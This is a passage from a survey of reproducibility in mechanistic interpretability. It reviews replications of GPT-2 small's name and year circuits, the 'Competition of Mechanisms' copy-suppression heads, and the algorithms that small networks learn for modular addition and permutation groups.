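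Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation partly defines the task, and they don't conclude that one setting is correct. Setting activations to zero tests which components determine that a name comes next as well as which name, while replacing them with their average over ABC prompts tests only the choice of name. They illustrate this with a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a known program. One connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. A circuit needs that connection under zero ablation but not under resample ablation, so two correct analyses can produce different circuits. This argument defends choices that change the question, but not the choice of how many prompts to average over, because more prompts give a better estimate of the same quantity.

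Scores for other circuits vary at least as widely. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), which studies temporarily ambiguous sentences, reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one circuit and 0.07 for another, where 1 means a perfect match. Even GPT-2 small's success rate on the name task varies between papers. Wang and colleagues report 99.3%, counting a success whenever "Mary" scored higher than "John". Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, had the model generate its answer and found 92%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% for its own run and regards about 80% as normal.

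### Comparison with random circuits

A score of 87% is also hard to interpret without knowing how well some other set of connections would do. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the question into statistical tests. Three of them describe an ideal circuit:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each do better on about half of the inputs. The test allows 40% to 60%.
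- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to that of the full model.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random path added to it.

Two circuits compiled from known programs passed all three tests, while the name circuit failed all three. The name circuit did better than the full model on only 24% of inputs, and about 20% of its connections could be removed without reducing its faithfulness. Removing more connections sometimes raised faithfulness and sometimes lowered it, which Shi and colleagues attribute partly to the negative heads.

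Differences in ablation may explain why the 24% seems to contradict the median above 100% that Miller and colleagues obtained by ablating connections. Shi and colleagues used an earlier team's setup, which ablates connections at every token position and takes the replacements from single prompts. Both choices lowered the score in Miller and colleagues' experiments. The proportion of inputs on which the circuit wins therefore depends on the ablation too, and the result of the equivalence test might as well.

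The circuit did much better in comparisons with random circuits. It was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, and removing it did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. These comparisons support the localization claim more directly than the 87% does. They show that the published connections matter more than random ones, though not that the list includes exactly the right connections.

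### The same jobs in different heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, extended the study to Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, extracting circuits from them over 300 billion tokens of training. Name movers appeared after about 2 to 8 billion tokens in models of different sizes, when the models learned the task or just before.

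Individual heads did not always keep the same function. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion, but the model continued to perform well on the task. Heads that predict the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", also changed. Head 5.9 lost this function late in training, just as head 11.0 began to perform more of it.

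Tigges and colleagues measured each step of the algorithm to find out whether it had also changed. For one step, they ablated the S-inhibition heads' input to the name movers and divided the effect by the effect of ablating all the earlier heads that feed the name movers. A high ratio means that the name movers depend mainly on the S-inhibition heads, as the algorithm requires. The ratios were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the answer. They were stable through training and also high in larger models.

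There were two notable differences from GPT-2 small. The smallest model that learned the task had no duplicate-token heads in its circuit. And the heads that suppress repeated words lower the right name's logit in GPT-2 small, but in the Pythia models they helped by lowering the wrong name's. These heads act when both names are already likely, and they suppress the one that has appeared more often. Their behavior is much the same in both families, but their effect on the answer has the opposite sign, so a replication would succeed if it tested the behavior and fail if it tested only the effect.

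This is good evidence that the algorithm isn't a quirk of one training run. But Tigges and colleagues looked for types of head that earlier work had already described, so a ratio of 50% leaves room for other processes. All the Pythia models were also trained on the same data. Outside that family, Wang and colleagues looked briefly at GPT-2 medium and found that some heads that directly affect its output don't attend to either name, which suggests a more complicated process.

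### Automatic circuit finding

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand. Most newer methods score every connection automatically and keep the highest-scoring ones. To compare such methods, Mueller and colleagues fixed the replacement prompts in advance and defined faithfulness as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, C the circuit, N the full model and ∅ the model with everything ablated. Subtracting m(∅) removes the credit a circuit would get for whatever the ablated model can already do. They calculated f for circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the connections and measured how far it strayed from 1 across all these sizes. In their main score, 0 is therefore best, and no single choice of circuit size determines the result.

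They also trained a small model to perform the name task with a known circuit, so they could check whether each method ranked the true connections above the others. A perfect ranking scores 1 on this test, and guessing should score 0.5.

| Method | Distance from GPT-2 small (0 is best) | Distance from Qwen 2.5 0.5B (0 is best) | Ranking of known connections (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
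| Patching each connection in turn | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Scoring whole components, not connections | 0.27–0.38 | 0.20–0.33 | 0.30–0.62 |

EAP (edge attribution patching) uses gradients to estimate what would happen if each connection were patched, which is much faster than patching them all. EAP-IG-inputs improves the estimate by taking several steps between the two prompts, and it performed best overall across the benchmark's tasks and models. Patching each connection exactly worked best for the name task in GPT-2 small but poorly in Qwen, perhaps because the computation required limited Mueller and colleagues to fewer examples.

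The last column complicates the ranking because EAP with mean ablation was somewhat better than EAP-IG-inputs at picking out the known connections, though much worse at reproducing GPT-2 small's behavior. The known circuit comes from one specially trained model, so this result may not generalise, but it fits Lin and Liu's point that validation is not identification. Mean ablation is also at a disadvantage on the behavioral score because the evaluation uses replacements from individual prompts.

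A modern search can find connections that reproduce the behavior in GPT-2 small very closely, and similar searches succeed in newer models. An AI agent that reports the published heads would be weaker confirmation, since it may have memorized them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit and lists its "canonical" heads.

### The year circuit

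Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, prompted GPT-2 small with text such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". A sensible continuation is any number above 32. They scored the model by adding up the probabilities of the later years and subtracting those of the other years. Its average score was 81.7%.

Their circuit consists of seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 and the MLPs in layers 8 to 11. To test it, they ran the connections outside the circuit on a prompt whose start year ended in 01, such as 1701, so that only the circuit received the real year. The score was 72.7%, which they report as 89.5% of the original (the rounded figures give 89.0%). When they reversed the test so that only the circuit received the 01 year, the score fell to −36.6%, which means the model favored impossible years.

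The roles of the heads and MLPs are fairly clear. The heads attend to the start year and copy it to the end of the prompt. The MLPs in layers 9 and 10 then raise the logits of later years, and the one in layer 11 favors roughly the next 50 years. The MLP in layer 8 works mostly through the other three. Cutting off its influence on them lowered performance by 39%, while cutting off its direct influence on the output lowered it by 14%.

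How the MLPs make the comparison is less certain. Hanna and colleagues found that no single neuron in the layer-10 MLP could do it. Each neuron pushes the output years in the same pattern whatever the start year, which changes only the strength of the push, but the correct cutoff has to move with the start year. Added together, the ten most important of the layer's 3,072 neurons produced a rough version of the comparison. They also found that the model arranges its representations of years in numerical order, which could help with arithmetic, but removing the ordered dimensions made little difference. Removing all the year information that a linear method could extract from the heads' output lowered the score only to 64.7%. They left open whether the MLPs compare numbers in some general way or look up memorised answers.

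The circuit transferred well to some new prompts. It recovered 98.8% of performance when the sentence described an event that started in one year and ended in another, and 88.9% for a price range. For a rising series of numbers it recovered only 67.8%, but adding another MLP and two heads raised this to 90.3%. When the prompt gave an event's end year and asked for its start, the same circuit caused GPT-2 small to wrongly predict a later year. The circuit's computation therefore doesn't depend on which of the two dates should be larger.

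Shi and colleagues tested a simplified version of this circuit, and it failed the same three ideal tests as the name circuit. It beat the full model on only 7% of inputs, and about half its connections were unnecessary. But it beat the random circuits, so the published components again seem important, even if the list is too long.

### Looking for the comparison with transcoders

In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire tried to find the year comparison with a different tool. It trained cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small. Each transcoder feature reads the input to one MLP and helps predict the outputs of that MLP and all later ones. The resulting dictionary had 589,824 features and a token accuracy of 59%.

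The researchers traced a single prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", and collected the features that contributed most to the ten most likely next tokens. They then varied the start year over about 100 prompts to see which output years each feature promoted. They copied this method from Hanna and colleagues, who had used it to examine neurons, so the two sets of results are fairly easy to compare.

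The results broadly matched. Information flowed from the end of the start year to the end of the prompt, mostly through features in later layers. Some of the most influential features promoted large numbers and suppressed small ones, and many of these also responded to larger numbers in ordinary text, including prices and percentages.

The details differed considerably. One of the strongest features promoted years above about 60 almost regardless of the start year, so it would favor 62 even after 90. Others were extremely narrow, with one contributing only for start years from 6 to 14 and another only for 11. A fairly influential feature promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Hanna and colleagues had not reported some of the numerical patterns that had their own features, including multiples of 5. The most surprising was a parity feature, which promoted even years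 after an odd start year. In ordinary text, it responded just before the second half of a contrast, such as "cons" in "pros and cons".

Both descriptions could be accurate, because the same total can be divided in different ways. Suppose an MLP raises the logits of "12" and "13" by 1 each. Two neurons might contribute (0.4, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.6). A transcoder could describe the same output with a large-number feature that contributes (0.7, 1.3) and an even-number feature that contributes (0.3, −0.3). Both pairs add up to (1, 1), but only the transcoder's pair includes a contribution that looks like parity.

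Parity could also be a real part of the computation that the original study was not designed to detect. Hanna and colleagues scored the total probability of all later years, so shifting probability from 13 to 14 when the start year is 11 would not change their score. The narrow features are consistent with a lookup table, a possibility Hanna and colleagues had left open. But transcoders are trained to use few features at a time, which might split one smooth operation into many special cases.

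The two accounts conflict if each is meant to list the parts that GPT-2 small actually uses. The neurons are part of the model, whereas the features belong to the transcoder. Goodfire calculated the features' contributions but did not test the features by intervening on them, so the parity feature is still a hypothesis about GPT-2 small. Goodfire also chose particularly clear or interesting examples by hand, and suggests that selecting features over several prompts might give a cleaner circuit. A useful next test would be to remove the parity feature's contribution from GPT-2 small itself and see whether odd years become more likely relative to even ones.

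### How the three claims fared

The localization claims hold up well in GPT-2 small, though not as exact lists of components. Both circuits clearly perform better than random circuits, but both include connections that seem unnecessary, and the backup heads show that a head's importance can depend on which other heads are working. The evidence that the same functions appear in other models is much stronger for the name circuit, which Tigges and colleagues found in a range of Pythia models, than for the year circuit, whose replication with transcoders also used GPT-2 small.

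A second team should expect to reproduce the 87% only if it copies the whole procedure, including the small number of prompts behind each average. With reasonable changes to the procedure, the same circuit can score well above 100%. The year circuit's 89.5% has not been tested as thoroughly, but it also depends on the choice of replacement prompt, and the circuit scored only 67.8% on a related task.

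The mechanism claim is better supported for the name task than for the year task. The three-step algorithm predicted an error outside the original prompts and also appeared in other models, although the role of the MLPs remains largely unexplained. For the year task, it's reasonable to expect a repeat study to find heads that carry the start year and MLPs that favor later years. Work with transcoders has added new candidate explanations for how those MLPs compare two numbers, but the question is still open.

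## Facts recalled against facts in the prompt: a formal reproduction

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 of GPT-2 small push the model away from the right answer in the name task, but towards it in the task used in *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024). That paper used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by" to study which components determine whether the model repeats "Google" from the prompt or recalls "Apple" from its weights. Three teams published reproductions in 2025. Some of their experiments stayed very close to the original, and others changed the prompts, the metric or the model.

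### How the original experiment worked

Ortu and colleagues built 10,000 prompts for GPT-2 small and another 10,000 for Pythia 6.9B. They took the facts and the false alternatives from CounterFact, a dataset Meng and colleagues made for their work on editing. Every answer was a single token, and the model was supposed to give the true answer when the false statement was left out. With the false statement included, GPT-2 small repeated the false answer 96% of the time.

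To see when the model starts to lean one way, the team used logit inspection, also called the logit lens. It takes the matrix W_U, which normally produces the logits after the last layer, and applies it at an earlier layer l:

logits at layer l = W_U · norm(h_l)

The same multiplication works on the output of a single attention step, MLP or head. For each of these, the team computed

Δ = logit of the false answer − logit of the true answer

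so a component with a positive Δ favors "Google" and one with a negative Δ favors "Apple".

In the first five layers, Δ was close to zero. In later layers the false answer led, and attention contributed more to its lead than the MLPs did. This comparison counts only what a component adds directly to the final token's logits. It leaves out the contribution an MLP makes by supplying information for a later head to move, so the result doesn't contradict the evidence from causal tracing that MLPs play a role in recalling facts.

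A few heads accounted for much of the effect. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, the name movers from the name circuit, were among those that most favored the false answer. Here they copy "Google" instead of "Mary". Heads 10.7 and 11.10 favored the true answer, "Apple", and supplied 33% and 37% of the total negative Δ in the network. Ortu and colleagues were surprised to find that these two heads also attend mainly to "Google". The heads favor the true answer by lowering the logit of "Google", and they add less to the logit of "Apple" than the average head in their layers.

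The team then intervened on the two heads. In each, they multiplied the attention weight from the last token to "Google" by α and left the other weights alone, which increases the head's suppression of "Google" in proportion. They tried 2, 5, 10 and 100 for α and found that 5 worked best. Changing two of GPT-2 small's 33,264 attention weights raised its share of true answers from 4% to 50%. In Pythia, changing three weights raised the share from 30% to 50%.

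### Repeating the numbers

Wiegman, Perotti and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the work in GPT-2 and confirmed the main localization claims, that the competition happens mostly in later layers and that a small set of specialised attention heads drives it. TMLR (2025), a machine-learning journal, gave the paper its Reproducibility Certification.

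They also added a second metric, logits normalised with the softmax function, the usual conversion of logits s into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

This check is sensible because Ortu and colleagues had described both mechanisms as growing stronger with depth because both logits rose, from below 1 to about 15. Adding the same amount to every token's logit would also make both rise, but it would leave the prediction unchanged. A normalised score rises only if a token's logit increases relative to the rest of the vocabulary. The claims about location held under the new metric, which was not guaranteed, since the choice between logits and probabilities had mattered a good deal in the patching experiments.

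The other two reproductions allow a direct comparison of numbers. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) reran the original experiments on the original prompts. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, also started from the original code. However, they had to collect it from several branches, modify many of the scripts and fix errors that had made results disagree.

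Dotsinski and colleagues also found that many prompts did not meet the stated condition. Without the false statement, the true answer was GPT-2 small's top prediction for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. For Pythia the number was 9,137. They pooled the two sets and selected 6,098 prompts for which GPT-2 small's top prediction was the true answer without the false statement, and either the true or the false answer with it. The table compares the results for GPT-2 small, with Campregher and colleagues' rerun in the third column and the corrected prompts in the fourth.

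| | Original | Rerun, same prompts | Repeat, corrected prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prompts | 10,000 | 10,000 | 6,098 |
| True answers, model unchanged | 4.13% | 4.12% | 4.98% |
| True answers, both heads disabled | 0.65% | 0.65% | – |
| True answers, attention × 5 | about 50% | 50.3% | 46.2% |
| Best multiplier | 5 | 10 (52.7%) | only 5 used |

The rerun got the same result as the original, although it disabled only the two heads' attention to the false answer and the original removed the heads altogether. Only the best multiplier differed. The difference changes little, but there is no obvious reason why the same code would give a different value on the same prompts. The 46.2% excludes prompts on which the boosted model gave neither answer, and including them would lower it to 44.6%.

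Campregher and colleagues added a necessary control for the localization claim by boosting randomly chosen heads in the same layers by moderate amounts. GPT-2 small mostly kept giving the false answer, so the effect is specific to heads 10.7 and 11.10.

### Is it recall?

Despite the agreement on 50%, the prompts have a problem. In 62.3% of the prompts for GPT-2 small, the subject contains the true answer, as in "Microsoft Office 2007" or "Honda Aviator". The model may be able to copy the first word of the product's name instead of recalling who makes it.

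Campregher and colleagues separated the prompts that contained the true answer from those that didn't, and boosted the heads tenfold. GPT-2 small gave the true answer to 71% of the prompts that contained it. On the rest, it gave the true answer 23% of the time and neither answer 45% of the time. Much of the apparent contest between memory and copying was therefore between two words that the model could copy. Pythia's results depended less on such prompts. Only 29% of its prompts contained the true answer, and boosting raised the share of true answers on the others from about 30% to about 40%.

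This also weakens one of the original localization claims, that early layers hold the true answer at the subject's tokens. Dotsinski and colleagues reproduced the pattern in GPT-2 small, but it disappeared for prompts about arts and entertainment, whose subjects rarely name the answer. For Pythia, they argue that even the original results did not support the claim.

The teams also disagree about what heads 10.7 and 11.10 do. Ortu and colleagues presented them as supporting the factual mechanism by penalising the false answer. The copy suppression that McDougall and colleagues found in head 10.7 would apply to true and false words alike. Wiegman and colleagues call the heads "copy regulators", which penalise copying of the false answer and reward copying of true information.

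In the experiment that best distinguishes these accounts, Campregher and colleagues put the true answer in the first sentence of the prompt, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". Boosting the heads did more harm here than it should if they act only against falsehoods. GPT-2 small's share of true answers fell below 90% with a multiplier of 5 and below 70% with a multiplier of 10. Pythia's also fell below 70% with a multiplier of 10, and its wrong answers were mostly "the" or "also".

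This is strong evidence for general copy suppression and against any account in which the heads can tell true statements from false ones. Wiegman and colleagues' account may still be partly right. The boosting changed attention only to the answer in the first sentence, so it didn't test how the heads treat a true answer that appears inside the subject, such as "Microsoft". The heads could conceivably help the model copy the answer from the subject, though their low contribution to the true answer's logit in the original data makes this less likely.

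Wiegman and colleagues' other new result is that boosting several of the fact-supporting heads together can raise accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects, and that suppressing the heads that copy the false answer raises it further. This matters for magnitude claims because the effects of single heads on accuracy can't be added up to predict the effect of a group. The heads need not interact for this to happen. Suppose that "Google" leads "Apple" by 3 logits and that boosting either head cuts the lead by 2. Boosting one head doesn't change the answer, but boosting both makes "Apple" win, even though their effects on the logits simply add.

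### Changing the wording and the subject

The 50% depends heavily on how the prompt is written. Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the second sentence with a question, as in "What company developed iPhone? Answer:". GPT-2 small then gave the true answer 49.8% of the time with no change to its heads, about as often as it had after boosting on the original prompts. Repeating the sentence word for word was evidently a strong cue to copy. With both the question and the boosting, they report 94.0%, but that figure again excludes the roughly 1,400 prompts on which the model gave neither answer. Across all 4,329 questions, the model gave the true answer 63.5% of the time.

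Smaller changes in wording also affected the results. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced "Redefine" with "Review", boosting produced true answers on 30.8% of prompts, compared with 50.2% when they used "Validate" instead. Campregher and colleagues tried nine combinations of sentence structure, using openings such as "Many people know". Before boosting, the share of true answers ranged from 0.1% to 22%, and a multiplier of 5 raised it to between 29% and 77%. Boosting helped in every combination, so the direction of the effect is robust, but its size depends on the phrasing.

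The effect of boosting also depended on subject matter. Dotsinski and colleagues used an automatic classifier to sort GPT-2 small's prompts by topic, and found that vehicles and computers accounted for more than half. After boosting, the true answer won in those two categories and in one for internet and telecoms, but the false answer still won in all the others. Boosting had even less effect in a second dataset, mostly about entertainment, sport and law, though only 228 prompts remained after filtering.

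They conclude that the important heads change with the topic. In GPT-2 small, at least part of this has a simpler explanation, because the vehicle and computer prompts are also the ones that tend to contain the answer. Campregher and colleagues found that the strength of GPT-2 small's main heads varies with the type of answer, but the heads keep favoring the same side, whether that is the recalled fact or the one in the prompt.

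The evidence for specialisation is better in Pythia 6.9B, where head 24.5 favours the false answer when the answers are locations and the true answer when they are languages. Its average Δ over all prompts is only 0.03, so a search that ranks heads by their average would miss it. Campregher and colleagues suspect that larger models specialise more, but they compared only two models, from different families, and say a proper test would need several sizes from one family.

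### What the original code can settle

Access to the original code makes a replication more likely to agree with the original result, whether or not the claim is true. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2025), in *The reliability of replications*, measured this effect in social science by asking 85 teams to repeat a study of immigration and policy preferences. Teams with the code matched the original results in sign and statistical significance 95.7% of the time, compared with 89.3% for teams with only a description.

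The rerun confirmed that Ortu and colleagues' code and data produce the published percentages. It also reproduced, almost to the second decimal place, an experiment in which most prompts gave away the answer. Campregher and colleagues found that problem only because they also split the data and tested a rival explanation. A reimplementation might have exposed the faulty filter sooner, since a team that rebuilt the dataset from its description would have ended up with different prompts. The three reproductions are also not fully independent, because Maria Heuss of the University of Amsterdam co-authored all three.

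Reusing the original code also means reusing its choice of method. The claims about layers and about attention rest on logit inspection, which can mislead, especially in early layers. Dotsinski and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they extended the work to Llama 3.1 8B. Logit inspection showed almost nothing in the first 15 layers, and about half of the final logits appeared in the last layer alone. They found one head, 27.20, that strongly favored the false answer, while support for the true answer was spread over many heads. Disabling that head, or boosting the two heads that most favored the true answer, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. The experiment doesn't show whether Llama has no counterparts to heads 10.7 and 11.10 or logit inspection failed to find them.

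Studies using other methods give some independent support for the distinction between stopping a model from copying and getting it to recall. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) used prompts about capital cities and made a model give the answer from the prompt 88% of the time by scaling a single head. Strengthening the heads that favored the true answer never raised the rate of true answers above 20%. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry in Gemma 2, T5Gemma and OLMo 2, using a vector added to the activations. Slight steering toward copying made the models copy at any of the tested token positions. Steering away from copying worked best in early to middle layers, and at the subject and the last token it greatly reduced copying without restoring the remembered fact.

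## Networks that learn modular addition and group multiplication

When a small network learns exact mathematics, researchers can run it on every possible input, know the right answer to each, and can often write the candidate algorithms as formulas. Researchers who study fact recall have no exact standard to compare a proposed mechanism with, because nobody can write down the correct procedure for recalling a fact. Teams that trained nearly identical networks on exact mathematics published incompatible accounts of how the networks work, even though mechanism claims should be easier to confirm here than anywhere else.

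### Adding on a circle

Modular addition is clock arithmetic. Three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised those pairs but answered the others correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

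According to Nanda and colleagues, the trained network adds a and b in three steps:

1. It represents a by cos(wₖa) and sin(wₖa), where wₖ = 2πk/113, for a few whole numbers k called key frequencies. This puts a on a circle at the angle wₖa. It does the same for b.
2. It combines these values into the cosine and sine of wₖ(a+b), as in the identity cos(x+y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. It gives each candidate answer c the score Σₖ cos(wₖ(a+b−c)). The same kind of identity turns this into a weighted sum of the values from step 2, with fixed weights cos(wₖc) and sin(wₖc).

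The score peaks at the right answer because a cosine never exceeds 1, and equals 1 only when its angle is a whole number of turns. The angle 2πk(a+b−c)/113 is a whole number of turns only if 113 divides k(a+b−c). Since 113 is prime and k is smaller than 113, 113 must then divide a+b−c, which makes c the correct remainder. Every cosine in the sum therefore equals 1 at the correct c and is less than 1 at every other candidate.

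One frequency would therefore be enough if the network computed with perfect precision. To see why it uses several, take 50 + 80 = 130, which leaves a remainder of 17. The network's key frequencies were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and with equal weights they give these scores:

| Candidate c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
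| 16 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 9 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

With frequency 14 alone, the wrong answer 9 would trail the right one by only 0.002. The other frequencies lower its score, and the closest of these three wrong answers then trails by 2.4.

The cosine formula explained 95% of the variance in the network's logits. When Nanda and colleagues substituted the formula for the logits, the loss (the error that training minimises) fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, as if they had removed noise. They also trained four more networks that differed only in their seeds, and removed everything except the key frequencies from the logits of each:

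| Network | Key frequencies | Fall in loss after removing the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Main | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 70% |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 | 72% |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 | 70% |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 | 73% |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 | 74% |

The network used a handful of frequencies in all four repeats, but frequency 14 was never one of them, so a claim that it uses frequency 14 would not have replicated. The size of the effect also varied very little, probably because one team kept the task, the architecture and the measurement fixed.

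### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59. Model B had ordinary attention, while Model A had constant attention and so could not vary how much weight it gave each number. Both learned the task perfectly and arranged the numbers on circles, but only Model B behaved as though it added angles, the method Zhong and colleagues call the Clock.

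They concluded that Model A uses another method, the Pizza, which averages the two points on the circle. The midpoint between a and b is

cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The second factor is a direction at half the angle of the sum. The first factor can be negative, which reverses that direction, and its size depends on how far apart a and b are. The network can deal with the reversal by taking absolute values, which is easy with ReLU units, the standard units that pass positive inputs on and turn negative ones into zero. Adding angles requires multiplication instead. For one frequency, the two methods give these scores:

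- Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

Because of the extra factor, the pizza algorithm can't distinguish some pairs of inputs using a single circle. On a 12-hour dial, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10. A network therefore needs several circles, so that some can distinguish pairs that others can't. When Zhong and colleagues left Model A only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, Model A scored 91.4% and Model B scored 100%.

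The extra factor also gives a way to tell the two methods apart. At the right answer, cos(w(a+b−c)) is 1, so the Clock's logit for that answer should not depend on a−b, while the Pizza's should. Zhong and colleagues tested this with distance irrelevance, which is the variation in the correct logit among pairs with the same a−b, averaged over the possible differences and divided by the variation over all pairs. A value near 0 means that a−b almost determines the logit. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85. They also compared how a logit responds to small changes in each of the two inputs. The responses had a similarity of 99.37% in Model A, as the Pizza requires, but 33.36% in Model B.

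When the network had a single circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in Model A's logits. The Clock formula is wrong for this network but explained about 75%, because the two formulas share a factor. Circles, a few frequencies and a fairly good fit to the Clock formula are therefore weak evidence that a network uses the Clock. Stronger evidence requires writing down a rival formula and comparing the fits.

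Zhong and colleagues also mixed the two kinds of attention in varying proportions. The networks switched from Pizza to Clock as the share of ordinary attention rose, and wider networks needed a larger share to switch. But the choice between Clock and Pizza covers a minority of the networks that solved the task. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers they trained had circular embeddings, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the team mostly left for later analysis.

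### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both methods carry out the same, more general algorithm. In the example of 50 + 80, a step of 8 at frequency 14 takes a point almost exactly once around the circle, because 14 × 8 = 112. The numbers 1, 9, 17, 25 and 33 lie next to one another as a result, and a neuron with this frequency responds to them similarly. McCracken and colleagues call such a run an approximate coset. Each frequency sorts the numbers into different runs, and the right answer stands out because it is in the favoured run at every frequency. They compare this to the Chinese remainder theorem, by which the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 together identify any number below 91.

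They tested the idea on networks with one to four layers by replacing neurons with fitted sine waves, and accuracy mostly held. Their theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows with the logarithm of the modulus, and the counts in trained networks closely followed a logarithmic curve. At this level of description, Clock and Pizza can both be right, just as two programs can run the same search with different data structures.

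Later that year, some of the same researchers took a stronger position in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' example models and examined the inputs to the MLP neurons, one frequency at a time. These inputs should form a ring if attention had already added the angles, and a filled disc if it had only added the two vectors. In both models they formed a filled disc, and two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance. The team reports the same pattern across hundreds of circuits and concludes that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

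This is good evidence that Model B does not finish adding the angles before its MLP, but it does not explain the difference in outputs, where Model B scored 0.85 for distance irrelevance and Model A 0.17. Both models could start from a disc and differ in how well the later weights correct for the short vectors near its centre. The dispute is then whether such a difference makes them two algorithms or two versions of one, which depends partly on how much detail the word "algorithm" should include.

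The original claim was also less specific than the version that later papers criticized. Nanda and colleagues wrote that attention and the MLP compute the sum together. In their main network, only two of the four attention heads multiplied terms for a and b, at frequencies 35 and 52, which apparently left the MLP to do this for the other three frequencies. Their results may also be compatible with those of McCracken and colleagues. Nanda and colleagues fitted products of sines and cosines to the neurons' outputs, while McCracken and colleagues fitted plain sums to the inputs of the first layer's neurons. The ReLU between a neuron's input and output can create products from sums, so both fits can be good. Barez and colleagues describe trigonometric identities as the algorithm recovered from these networks. That description is best supported for the circles and the final scores, while step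 2 is disputed.

### Permutations as matrices

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. Another is the set of permutations, or rearrangements, of some objects. Three objects have six permutations and five have 120. The product ab means "do b, then a", and the order usually matters.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks multiply group elements by multiplying matrices. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each element a, such that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). For example, if three objects sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, every permutation of them is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a 2 × 2 matrix can describe. Under this proposal, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹),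 where c⁻¹ undoes c. When c = ab, the product is the identity matrix, whose trace is 2 in the triangle example, while wrong candidates score 0 or −1.

For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)). Nanda and colleagues' algorithm is therefore a special case of the proposal, which generalizes frequencies to representations.

Chughtai and colleagues' main network learned to compose permutations of five objects. It relied mainly on two of the group's seven basic representations: the sign, a single number that records whether a permutation amounts to an even or odd number of swaps, and the "standard" representation, which uses 4 × 4 matrices. The traces of these two explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Of 128 neurons, 7 dealt only with the sign, 119 only with the standard representation, and 2 never fired. The team could recover the matrices ρ(ab),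 which represent the product of the two inputs, almost perfectly from the neurons. Removing the standard part of ρ(ab) raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Both MLPs and transformers gave similar results when trained on six other groups.

### Permutations as cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the setup, training 128 networks on permutations of five objects and 100 on permutations of six, but reached a different conclusion. They found a method that doesn't require matrix multiplication, in which neurons sort permutations into cosets, such as all the permutations that send object 1 to position 3.

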